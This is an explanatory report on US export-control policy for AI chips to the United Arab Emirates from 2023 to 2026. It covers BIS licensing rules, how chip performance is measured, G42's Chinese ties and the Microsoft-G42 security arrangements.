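# How US policy on UAE access to AI chips changed between the Biden and Trump administrations

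## How US chip licensing works and where the UAE stood in it

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised processors, usually called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. American firms design most of the best ones, and US law lets the government decide which foreign buyers may have them. US policy towards the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a rich Gulf federation with plans to become a world centre for AI, changed four times between 2023 and 2026. At the start of 2023, the UAE faced no US licensing rule aimed at AI chips. By the end of that year, its suppliers needed a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped the computing power that could go to the country. The Trump administration abandoned the cap that May, and in July 2026 it let the UAE government and the country's leading AI company buy chips without a licence.

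G42 is an Abu Dhabi group that develops AI models and runs data centres. Core42 is its cloud and infrastructure subsidiary. MGX, also based in Abu Dhabi, invests in AI firms and the data centres they use. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, has chaired both G42 and MGX, so American officials who negotiate with either company are in practice also negotiating with the ruling family. The main seller of the chips is Nvidia, a Californian company whose processors dominate the market for training AI models.

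### Licences, presumptions and exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. High-end AI chips and the servers that contain them, known in the EAR as advanced computing items, have their own entries on the control list. The rules still apply after a chip's first sale. Resale from Dubai to another country counts as a "reexport", and a transfer from one UAE company to another counts as an "in-country transfer". Either can need US approval.

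A licence requirement makes a sale subject to prior government approval but does not ban it. How much it restricts sales depends on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches to it. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant a licence unless they have a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can change the review policy without changing the requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which improved sellers' chances of approval but still required them to apply.

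Some sales that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR. The exporter checks that the item, the destination and the buyer meet the stated conditions, keeps records and ships without applying for a licence. Much of the practical difference between trusted and distrusted countries is how many of these exceptions exporters can use when selling to them.

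If no licence exception applies, the exporter must apply for a licence. For AI chips, the application must include a purchase order or equivalent contract and the total computing power of each item, according to the copy of the EAR's application rules on CustomsMobile. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity in the purchase order. A buyer therefore cannot get approval for a future build-out and specify the quantities later.

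The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* sets out the next steps. BIS looks at the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, it must approve the sale, announce that it intends to refuse, ask for more information or refer the file to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. BIS controls AI chips for reasons of "regional stability", a category that mainly concerns Defense and State; Energy's main interest is nuclear goods. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law behind them, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

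If the departments disagree on a license application, no single department has a veto. The application goes to an interagency body called the Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote, then to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes, and finally to the President.

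Officials must settle an application or send it to the President within 90 days. That period can be paused while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, while officials check the buyer on site, and while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government without which BIS would refuse the license. The rules therefore allow a buyer in Abu Dhabi to be kept waiting far longer than 90 days.

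A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the exporter must tell the buyer about any conditions. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and a false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. If BIS plans to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons and, where possible, changes that might lead to approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once a denial is final.

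### Country Groups and the UAE's missile listing

The destination matters because the EAR sorts countries into Country Groups by risk or trust. Group A contains members of the international bodies that coordinate export controls and other countries the United States trusts; those in column A:5 are eligible for the widest set of licence exceptions. Group B is a long list of ordinary trading partners, eligible for some exceptions. Group D is for countries of concern, and its columns give the type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear goods, D:3 for chemical and biological items, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group E covers embargoed countries and state supporters of terrorism. A country can belong to several groups.

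Until July 2026 the UAE was in country groups B, D:3 and D:4, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs called a "mixed position" in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. Group B made a range of licence exceptions available, but the two D listings removed many of them. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the Federal Register rule that ended this arrangement, gives the example of an exporter who could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a defence trade fair in the UAE. D:4 also brought extra restrictions on goods for rockets and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

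The missile listing dates from June 1992, when the Commerce Department named the places where exporters had to watch for missile projects. It named particular missiles or rockets for China, India and several other countries, but for the Middle East it listed only the names of fourteen countries, including Bahrain, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Missile Components* (Holmes, 1992), a US government news report, quoted the official in charge as saying that the list "should not be viewed as a sanction". By September 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2008) listed the UAE for two reasons unrelated to AI, chemical and biological items and missiles.

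The listing also did not accuse the UAE of building such weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes the country in its *United Arab Emirates Overview* as a member in good standing of the relevant treaties, with no known nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. The older concern was about goods passing through its ports. Dunne (2012), in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*, traced this traffic back to 1982, when a shipment of Chinese heavy water, a material used in some nuclear reactors, moved through the UAE bound for the nuclear programmes of India and Argentina. Traders later used the country to procure or move goods for nuclear programmes in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan, and the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had a base in Dubai.

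Dunne attributed this partly to geography. Dubai's Jebel Ali port was the largest transhipment hub in the Middle East, foreigners could easily set up companies in the free zones, and the UAE had long traded heavily with Iran. But the UAE also had no law on strategic trade until 2007, and by 2012 it had still not published the list of goods the law was supposed to control. BIS's tables don't give reasons for individual countries, so Dunne's history is best read as an explanation of why the UAE stayed listed. It can't explain why the UAE was first listed, since the 1992 list covered almost the whole region. Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinates missile export controls, might have helped the UAE's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* records that the UAE was not a partner.

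In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used existing country columns to extend its AI chip controls from China to a much wider set of countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required exporters to get a licence for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, a second and smaller trusted column. Exports to the UAE needed a licence because it was in D:4. Its D:3 listing made no difference to chips. Israel was also in D:4, but exports there were exempt because it was in A:6 as well.

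The same rule set a presumption of approval for the UAE, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This headquarters test applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese firm's data centre in Dubai needs a licence regardless of the UAE's own standing. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the bureau was still enforcing the test worldwide.

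By August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* listed the UAE in A:5 and no longer in Group D, while Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia remained in D. The UAE is the only A:5 country with no mark in any of the four columns for international control bodies.

### How BIS measures a chip

To say which chips need a licence, BIS uses a number called total processing performance (TPP). The October 2023 rule defines it as:

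TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The result is added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models do an enormous amount of this arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips usually process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for that. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

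Take the H100, the Nvidia chip that officials and lawyers often use as a yardstick. For the SXM version, which goes into large servers, Nvidia lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations a second) on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that speeds up the work by skipping some of the zeros in the data. BIS does not count sparsity, and a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet puts the speed without it at half, or 989.5. Nvidia's figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the 2 is taken care of:

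989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure gives the same TPP, since half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. On 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing uses more than AI does, the H100 performs 67 teraFLOPS, for a TPP of 4,288. BIS uses the highest value, so the lower 64-bit result doesn't help an exporter.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into the top class if it has a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The 2023 rule also covered a second class of somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

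BIS also uses TPP to total whole shipments. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656. The January 2025 rule gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 chips, which the law firm Steptoe rounds to 50,000.

### The UAE's legal position, 2023 to 2026

The table's first row stops at August 2023 because Nvidia disclosed that month that the US government had begun to require licences for some of its sales to the Middle East, ahead of the general rule in October. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of the January 2025 rule, but it left them in the regulations. In June 2026 the 790 million allocation was still in *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. BIS continued to enforce the licence requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and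 D:5, and the UAE was still in D:4.

| Period | Position of the UAE |
|---|---|
| Before August 2023 | No licence requirement aimed at AI chips |
| After October 2023 | Licence required because of the D:4 listing, with a presumption of approval for most buyers |
| Under the January 2025 rule | Licence required, with a presumption of approval up to a national cap and a policy of denial above it |
| After May 2025 | Licence still required because of the D:4 listing; cap not enforced |
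| After July 2026 | No licence for government agencies and named companies, including G42 and Core42; licence required for other buyers |

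## Restricting sales: the UAE as a possible route to China, 2023

The Biden administration began to require licences for AI chips going to the Gulf because of China. American companies had needed permission to sell China their most powerful AI chips since October 2022, and officials suspected that Chinese buyers would look for the same chips, or for computing time on them, in other countries. The UAE was an obvious place to look because it had money and was building an AI industry as an alternative to oil income, and because G42 had built its computing systems with help from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications group under US sanctions.

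### What American officials feared

*Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023), published in the *New York Times*, gives the fullest account of US concerns that technology could reach China through the UAE. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought up G42 when Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House in June 2023. American officials believed the company was hiding how much work it did with China, and feared it could be a "conduit" for advanced US technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also discussed the issue with the Emiratis that year. The Americans wanted G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies and raised the prospect of sanctions. They also told the UAE it would have to choose between the United States and China on sensitive new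 technologies.

Much of this account comes from unnamed sources. Kathleen Waters, a National Security Council spokeswoman, would not discuss G42. She called the UAE an "important partner" but said the administration had "strong concerns about the P.R.C. seeking military and intelligence advantages" through American technology and data.

Members of Congress complained at first about loopholes in the chip controls rather than about the Gulf. In July 2023 Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Raimondo that Chinese firms had "identified workarounds" to the 2022 controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Urge Commerce to Tighten China Chip Controls* (2023), they wanted a stricter technical threshold and a response to Chinese firms' use of cloud computing. By October the Bureau of Industry and Security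 was describing similar workarounds, citing credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It did not name the countries involved.

A Chinese company could therefore try to use the UAE in several ways. It could get someone in Dubai to ship the chips on to China, which is what diversion ordinarily means. It could set up an Emirati subsidiary to buy chips. Or it could rent computing time from an Emirati data centre, which customs checks would not detect because no chip would cross a border.

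Neither the *Times* reporters nor the lawmakers identified a restricted chip that had reached China through G42, but the argument for licensing did not depend on one. Washington has little control over a chip once it has been delivered, so officials need to find out before the sale who will use it. Waiting for proof would have meant relying on intelligence agencies, and Mazzetti and Wong note that it is difficult to tell whether a foreign company that does business with China also has links to its military or security services. Licensing shifts some of that work to the exporter, who has to identify the buyer and explain how the chip will be used. American officials were already worried about Huawei's role in the UAE's networks when Washington agreed in 2020 to sell the country F-35 fighter jets, a sale that never went through.

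The argument's weakness is that companies in almost every industry have ties to China. If such ties are enough to make a buyer suspect, then most large technology companies outside the United States are suspect. A government that accepts the argument must still decide how strict a response it justifies, and in 2023 the Biden administration chose a fairly mild one.

### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

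Nvidia made the first restriction public in a securities filing dated 28 August 2023. It needed an additional licence to sell some of its A100 and H100 products, then its main chips for training AI models, to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". Citing a person familiar with the matter, Nellis and Cherney (2023) reported in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia, AMD* that AMD, a rival American chip designer, had received a letter with similar restrictions.

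Nvidia said the government had told it about the requirement during the fiscal quarter that ended on 30 July, so investors learned of it at least four weeks later. Sullivan's conversation with Sheikh Tahnoon took place in the same quarter. The requirement and the conversation may well be connected, but neither government said so.

Nvidia did not name the countries or give a reason, so both have to be inferred. The UAE was very probably one of the countries. Shilov, in *U.S. Bans Sales of Nvidia's H100, A100 GPUs to Middle East*, pointed out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both significant buyers of these chips, and both fell under the general rule when it appeared in October. As for the reason, officials had told Nvidia in 2022 that its first licence requirement, for China, was meant to keep chips from military users there.

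AMD received what the trade calls an "is informed" letter, and Nvidia's description of its own notice fits the same procedure. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, a senior BIS official, or someone that official designates, privately informs a company that certain transactions carry an unacceptable risk of diversion or of other conduct contrary to US interests. Under the EAR, the company then needs a licence for future transactions with the customer or country in the letter. The published export rules, which bind every seller, do not change, so a competitor without a letter can carry on selling unless some other rule stops it.

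BIS had used the same kind of letter for China a year earlier. Those letters also went to Nvidia and AMD, and McPherson (2022), a trade lawyer, traced them to section 744.21 of the EAR. In both years a public rule followed in October. A letter is quicker than a rule and gives other buyers less warning, so they have less chance to stock up. But outsiders can't tell what a letter covers, and they knew about the 2023 restriction only because Nvidia told its investors.

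BIS would neither confirm nor deny that it had acted against a particular company. A spokesperson, quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*, said, "The administration has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East," and cited the law that restricts BIS from releasing information about specific licences.

Nvidia expected no immediate material effect on its results, which is plausible given its sales. In the quarter to 30 July it sold $13.5 billion of products, of which just under $1.9 billion (about 13.9 per cent) went to all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan, including those in the Middle East. Demand also far exceeded supply, so Nvidia could sell any chip it could not ship to Abu Dhabi to someone else, though the Emirati buyer could not find an alternative as easily. Nvidia still warned investors that its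 results could suffer in the long run if the government refused licences to significant customers or was slow to grant them.

### The October 2023 rule

On 17 October BIS made the requirement a public rule that applied to every exporter. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memorandum *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), the rule was due to take effect a month later, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied it to some of the company's products immediately.

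The 2022 controls had covered sales to China and Macau. The new rule added most countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the UAE, which was already listed for missile-related reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the newly covered countries were in those groups because of concerns about national security or missile proliferation, or because they were under a US arms embargo. But it justified the licence requirement by citing the risk that chips sent to these countries would be diverted to China or Macau.

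The groups were a crude guide to diversion risk. Simpson Thacher counted more than 40 controlled destinations, and its list of those under the milder review policy includes Moldova, Mongolia and Yemen but not Singapore or Malaysia, which trade far more electronics with China. The UAE's inclusion therefore did not mean that BIS had found it diverted anything. But BIS also wrote that it wanted to impair diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC", a description that fits the UAE much better than Moldova.

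Nvidia told investors that the rule covered destinations including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The affected products now included the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100. Nvidia had made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the connections between chips, which kept them just outside the 2022 limits. The two lawmakers had asked BIS in July to lower the limit on connection speed. BIS instead dropped connection speed as a test and judged chips on their processing performance, so an Emirati buyer could not avoid the licence requirement by ordering the China models.

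US export controls could also apply to Nvidia's chips, even though they are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls can cover goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. The October rule extended the version for advanced chips to the same D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi could still need a US licence.

The review policy was much more lenient, with a presumption of approval for the UAE. The presumption applied even to G42, the company at the centre of American worries, because its headquarters are in Abu Dhabi, while a Chinese-owned data centre in the same city faced a presumption of denial. Officials could still refuse a G42 order for good reason, and could use intelligence in deciding, but the published policy gave them no special reason to refuse.

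BIS created an exception that let exporters ship some chips without applying for a licence. It covered less powerful data-centre chips and powerful chips that companies do not design or market for data centres. Exporters to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer before using the exception. Exporters to the UAE only had to meet its other conditions, which included a written purchase order and no military use or user.

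The rule did little about rented computing. BIS asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible new requirements, including checks on who their customers were, but did not yet impose any. If an Emirati company obtained a licence for its chips, a Chinese company might still rent time on them remotely unless the licence prohibited it.

### The allegations against G42 and its replies

Almost six weeks after the rule came out, the *Times* article made G42's Chinese connections a public issue. Mazzetti and Wong reported that the CIA and other agencies had warned about the company's work with Huawei and other large Chinese firms. Officials pointed to Huawei's part in building G42's technology infrastructure. They had also looked closely at Presight AI, a G42 subsidiary that sold surveillance software to police forces, some of it nearly identical to products popular with the Chinese police.

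G42 also had Chinese ties unrelated to chips that raised concerns. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic it worked with BGI Genomics, a Chinese biotechnology company, to distribute tests, and American officials feared that such dealings could put the genetic data of millions of people in Chinese hands. In March 2023 the Commerce Department put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. Bloomberg had also reported that early in 2023 G42 bought $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok.

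G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship for an Emirati one. The CIA had compiled a classified profile of him, but the reporters did not learn its conclusions. An earlier company of his, Pegasus, signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017 to develop surveillance technology for police forces. (The company is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name.) The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, found in corporate records that Pegasus had opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 with Xiao as its executive director, but could not establish what the subsidiary did.

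Gallagher took the case further in a letter to Raimondo dated 3 January 2024, which he signed without Krishnamoorthi. He wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). Without restrictions on G42, he argued, technology from Microsoft, Dell and other American firms was "at significant risk for diversion to G42's PRC-based affiliates". He added that Huawei might use G42 to obtain advanced hardware or cloud services it could not get under export controls. He also asked BIS to investigate whether G42 was using its links with an Abu Dhabi AI university and Carnegie Mellon to transfer technology illegally.

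Gallagher asked Commerce to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February any decision not to list one of them. Some press reports overstated this as a demand that Commerce list them all. A listing could have removed the advantage that the October rule gave G42. When BIS listed two Chinese chip designers that October, for example, it set a presumption of denial for licenses to supply them.

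G42 conceded some of this. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the *Times* that the company had begun talking to Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure. He said G42 had turned to American suppliers, including Nvidia, in 2023 to move away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". He maintained that G42 complied fully with US rules.

Two days after the article appeared, Xiao said at a conference in Abu Dhabi that he had not finished reading it (Gordon 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). He promised that G42 would protect any data American partners shared with it, but admitted that it lost that kind of control once data or AI models reached its own customers. The following week, G42 announced that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. Confino (2023), in *'We cannot work with both sides'*,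 interpreted this as G42 choosing the American side.

G42 took a harder tone when Gallagher's letter became public in January. Cabral (2024) reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties* that the company "categorically" denied any connection with the Chinese government or its military industries. G42 said that its partnerships with "some" Chinese entities were standard practice for a global technology company, and that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technology had been to align with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies.

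By January, the two sides agreed that G42 had used Chinese hardware and done business with Chinese companies. They disagreed about whether it had links to the Chinese state and its military, and the public evidence for such links was thin. The *Times* relied on officials' descriptions of classified reports. Gallagher's letter cited the *Times* article, so it is not fully independent of it. He also referred to documents his committee had reviewed, but did not publish them with the letter. *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the announcement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went further than the letter in at least one place. It accused a Chinese scientist with links to G42 of stealing American military-funded research, whereas Gallagher had written that the man worked on such research while enrolled in a Chinese government recruitment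 scheme.

G42's claim that its strategy since 2022 had been to avoid Chinese companies is also hard to reconcile with its purchase of ByteDance shares in early 2023, unless the strategy applied only to suppliers. The company may have meant that it was moving away from Chinese companies, not that it had already cut ties, which would also explain why it was still announcing the end of its Chinese hardware deals in December 2023. The most serious charge came later, when minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cited reports that G42 had provided US technology that helped improve China's missiles.

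The administration was pressing Abu Dhabi, but it had not warned all of G42's main American partners. Andrew Feldman, whose Californian company Cerebras was building a supercomputer with G42, said that no American official had raised these concerns with him or his colleagues. This suggests that officials wanted G42 to change its suppliers rather than to cut the company off. Focusing on G42 had limits, because the company was not the UAE's only channel for advanced technology work with China, as the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, pointed out.

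### Requirement, delay or refusal

"Hold" is an imprecise term for these restrictions on chip sales to the UAE, and some coverage at the time used a stronger one. Shilov's headline announced a ban, although his article described a licence requirement, under which a buyer can still get the chips. A licence requirement also differs from a delay, when officials have not yet answered an application, and from a refusal, when they have rejected it.

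Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement in August 2023, and BIS published the general version in October. If an order had no licence, the seller could not lawfully ship it until BIS approved the sale, so the word "hold" is fair to that extent.

The evidence of longer delays in 2023 is weak. In November Nvidia said it was working with customers in the Middle East to seek licences, which shows that some sales were waiting but not that BIS was unusually slow. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia expected its sales to China and the other affected destinations, which had made up about a quarter of its data-centre revenue, to fall significantly that quarter. But Nvidia gave no separate figure for the Middle East, and applications for China faced a presumption of denial, so the forecast doesn't show how BIS was handling the UAE's applications.

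Neither Nvidia nor BIS announced a refusal of a sale to the UAE in 2023. This is weak evidence that there were no refusals, because the law restricts what BIS may publish about individual licences. BIS said in August that it had not blocked sales, but that was before the general rule, and officials could truthfully have said this while many applications were unanswered. "Licence requirement" is the accurate term for what the administration imposed in 2023, and "hold" better describes the slowdown in licensing in 2024.

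## Trading access for security promises: the 2024 arrangements

In 2024 the Biden administration tried to use the licence requirement as leverage. It would let advanced chips into the UAE if G42 cut its ties with Chinese companies and accepted American checks on its data centres. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements, said that April, "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp" (The Straits Times, *MICROSOFT MAKES HIGHSTAKES AI PLAY IN TECH COLD WAR*).

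The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained the reasoning in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The administration assumed that foreign governments would put up with a lot of procedure to get the best technology. American companies could supply chips, AI models and cloud computing together, and China could not match that package at scale. Washington could attach conditions to licences to get commitments on security and on China that it had few other ways to get.

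In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, defended the approach, welcoming Microsoft's partnership with G42 because it pushed out Huawei (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Supporters also hoped to repeat the arrangement elsewhere. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 had announced $1 billion of projects in Kenya, where Huawei was already well established.

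G42 accepted the terms, at least in public. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that G42 "simply cannot do much more with" Chinese partners if it wanted closer relations with American ones. In October 2024, when asked about possible American caps on chip exports, he said he understood the US position. Another G42 executive told CSIS that the company was "just collateral damage" in the competition with China. He would even have accepted a rule that kept the newest chips in the United States for the first six months or so.

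Much of what outsiders know about the Emirati side comes from interviews CSIS conducted during a visit in late 2024. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the visitors but did not fund the research.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 had both shares and equipment to give up. A company representative told CSIS that G42 sold its passive stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023, the same month the *New York Times* reported on its Chinese ties. The sale became public in February 2024, when G42's $10 billion investment arm said it had "divested from all its investments in China".

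In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the stakes had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. CSIS called this "more of a reorganization than true divestment", which seems fair, since the same man still controlled the shares. The transfer is mainly evidence of how G42 interpreted a promise to cut ties. It has little bearing on the security of the chips, because a passive stake in ByteDance doesn't let ByteDance into a G42 data centre.

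Giving up Chinese hardware was a more expensive concession for G42. The company told CSIS that it had scrapped equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove the Huawei equipment.

G42 seems to have taken much of 2024 to remove its Chinese hardware. In May, The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024) cited a Politico report that G42 had "signaled a willingness" to replace it, and in late June Chhabra still described G42 as working closely with Huawei. By September, Semafor was reporting that G42 had removed every part with Chinese ties, even unplugged ones, from its older data centres and had built the new ones entirely with Western hardware.

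CSIS found it odd that China had not complained publicly, given how it had retaliated against other countries, and speculated that the two governments might have a quiet understanding. The stronger reason for doubt is that G42's promises did not bind other Emirati companies. In February 2024 the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered e&'s data centres. e& also owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest.

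The UAE offered Washington a separation from China limited to AI, and G42 was the only large company that had visibly carried it out. In private, one Emirati official told CSIS that "decoupling is the right word" for sensitive technology, while another said that policymakers would regard a complete break with China as "anathema". The UAE and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024.

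### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

Microsoft (2024) announced on 15 April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024), Raimondo helped to broker the deal, and Microsoft would get much of its money back through G42's payments for Azure. The investment did not settle who would get chips, and in May the two companies were only in initial talks about a further agreement that could transfer advanced chips to G42.

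The security promises were in a separate document called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Microsoft described it as binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

Microsoft later said that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and "know your customer" checks, which verify who is using a service. It also said it had consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the text in response.

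Press reports described more of the terms. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. It could not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and it needed Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or with militaries. Microsoft could audit G42's use of its technology, according to *New York Times* text reposted by DesPardes as *An AI Deal as a Diplomatic Weapon*.

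Microsoft disclosed the topics the agreement covers but not its text, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a breach, what the penalty is, or whether either government has any right to enforce the agreement.

### The slowdown in licensing

On 30 May 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials had slowed licensing of large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the national security implications of AI development there. The Air Freight News version of the report, *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, said that Bloomberg's sources did not know how long the review would last and that officials had not defined a "large" shipment. AJOT's version added that the talks covered who would manage and secure the sites. The Commerce Department said only that it reviewed such applications thoroughly with other departments.

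Officials had neither approved nor refused these sales, and China was only one of their reasons for the delay. According to a second Bloomberg report, which TechCentral republished in July, Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break completely with Chinese companies. Others worried about Microsoft's security failures, which a government report had recently criticised, or about sending advanced AI to Gulf states with poor human rights records. Some compared the spread of Nvidia's chips to nuclear proliferation.

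Officials and others involved discussed several safeguards. Microsoft could keep the most sensitive equipment in a restricted area, or staff in the United States could run the whole site remotely. Some people suggested a kill switch on the chips.

Republicans in Congress were pressing the administration to be stricter. Senator Marco Rubio said in May that he had "serious concerns" about whether Raimondo's department was adequately protecting advanced American technology. On 11 July, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, two senior House Republicans, released a letter asking for an assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the Microsoft deal went ahead (Caixin Global, 2024).

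### The September statement and the data-centre programme

President Biden received Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan on 23 September, during the first visit to Washington by a president of the UAE. Sheikh Mohamed asked for better access to American technology, according to GZERO Media's *Biden and Sheikh Mohammed talk AI* (2024). The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) welcomed Microsoft's investment and mentioned safeguards for both countries' security. Biden also named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status only India shared.

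Jake Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon issued a separate text on AI the same day, published by the White House as *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It listed eight areas for cooperation, from cybersecurity to clean energy. They acknowledged "the vital importance of safeguards and protections" for the most advanced technologies and said their governments intended to support "efficient licensing". The text did not specify a number of chips, a deadline or a security standard. Officials were to work out a memorandum of understanding between the two governments later.

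A week later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered a more concrete route by allowing data-centre operators to become validated end users (*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 2024). Once US agencies had approved an operator, exporters could ship chips to it without a new licence each time. BIS already ran a similar programme for companies in China and India. The new version took effect on 2 October and was open to data centres in any country where AI chip exports required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, so operators in the UAE could apply.

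According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an operator had to list its current and potential customers in its application, unless the law prevented it. It had to disclose dealings with organisations on American restriction lists, explain who could enter the building or log in to the computers, and say how much computing power each kind of work would need. It also had to show how it would keep prohibited suppliers' technology out of its systems.

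Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then assess the operator and consider whether its government had given Washington assurances about the safe use of the technology. An approved operator had to let American officials inspect its records on site and report every six months on its stock of chips, its customers and how those customers used the chips. It could not pass chips to another company in the same country. The agencies could add conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the operator gave to users from countries of concern, and could suspend or revoke the approval.

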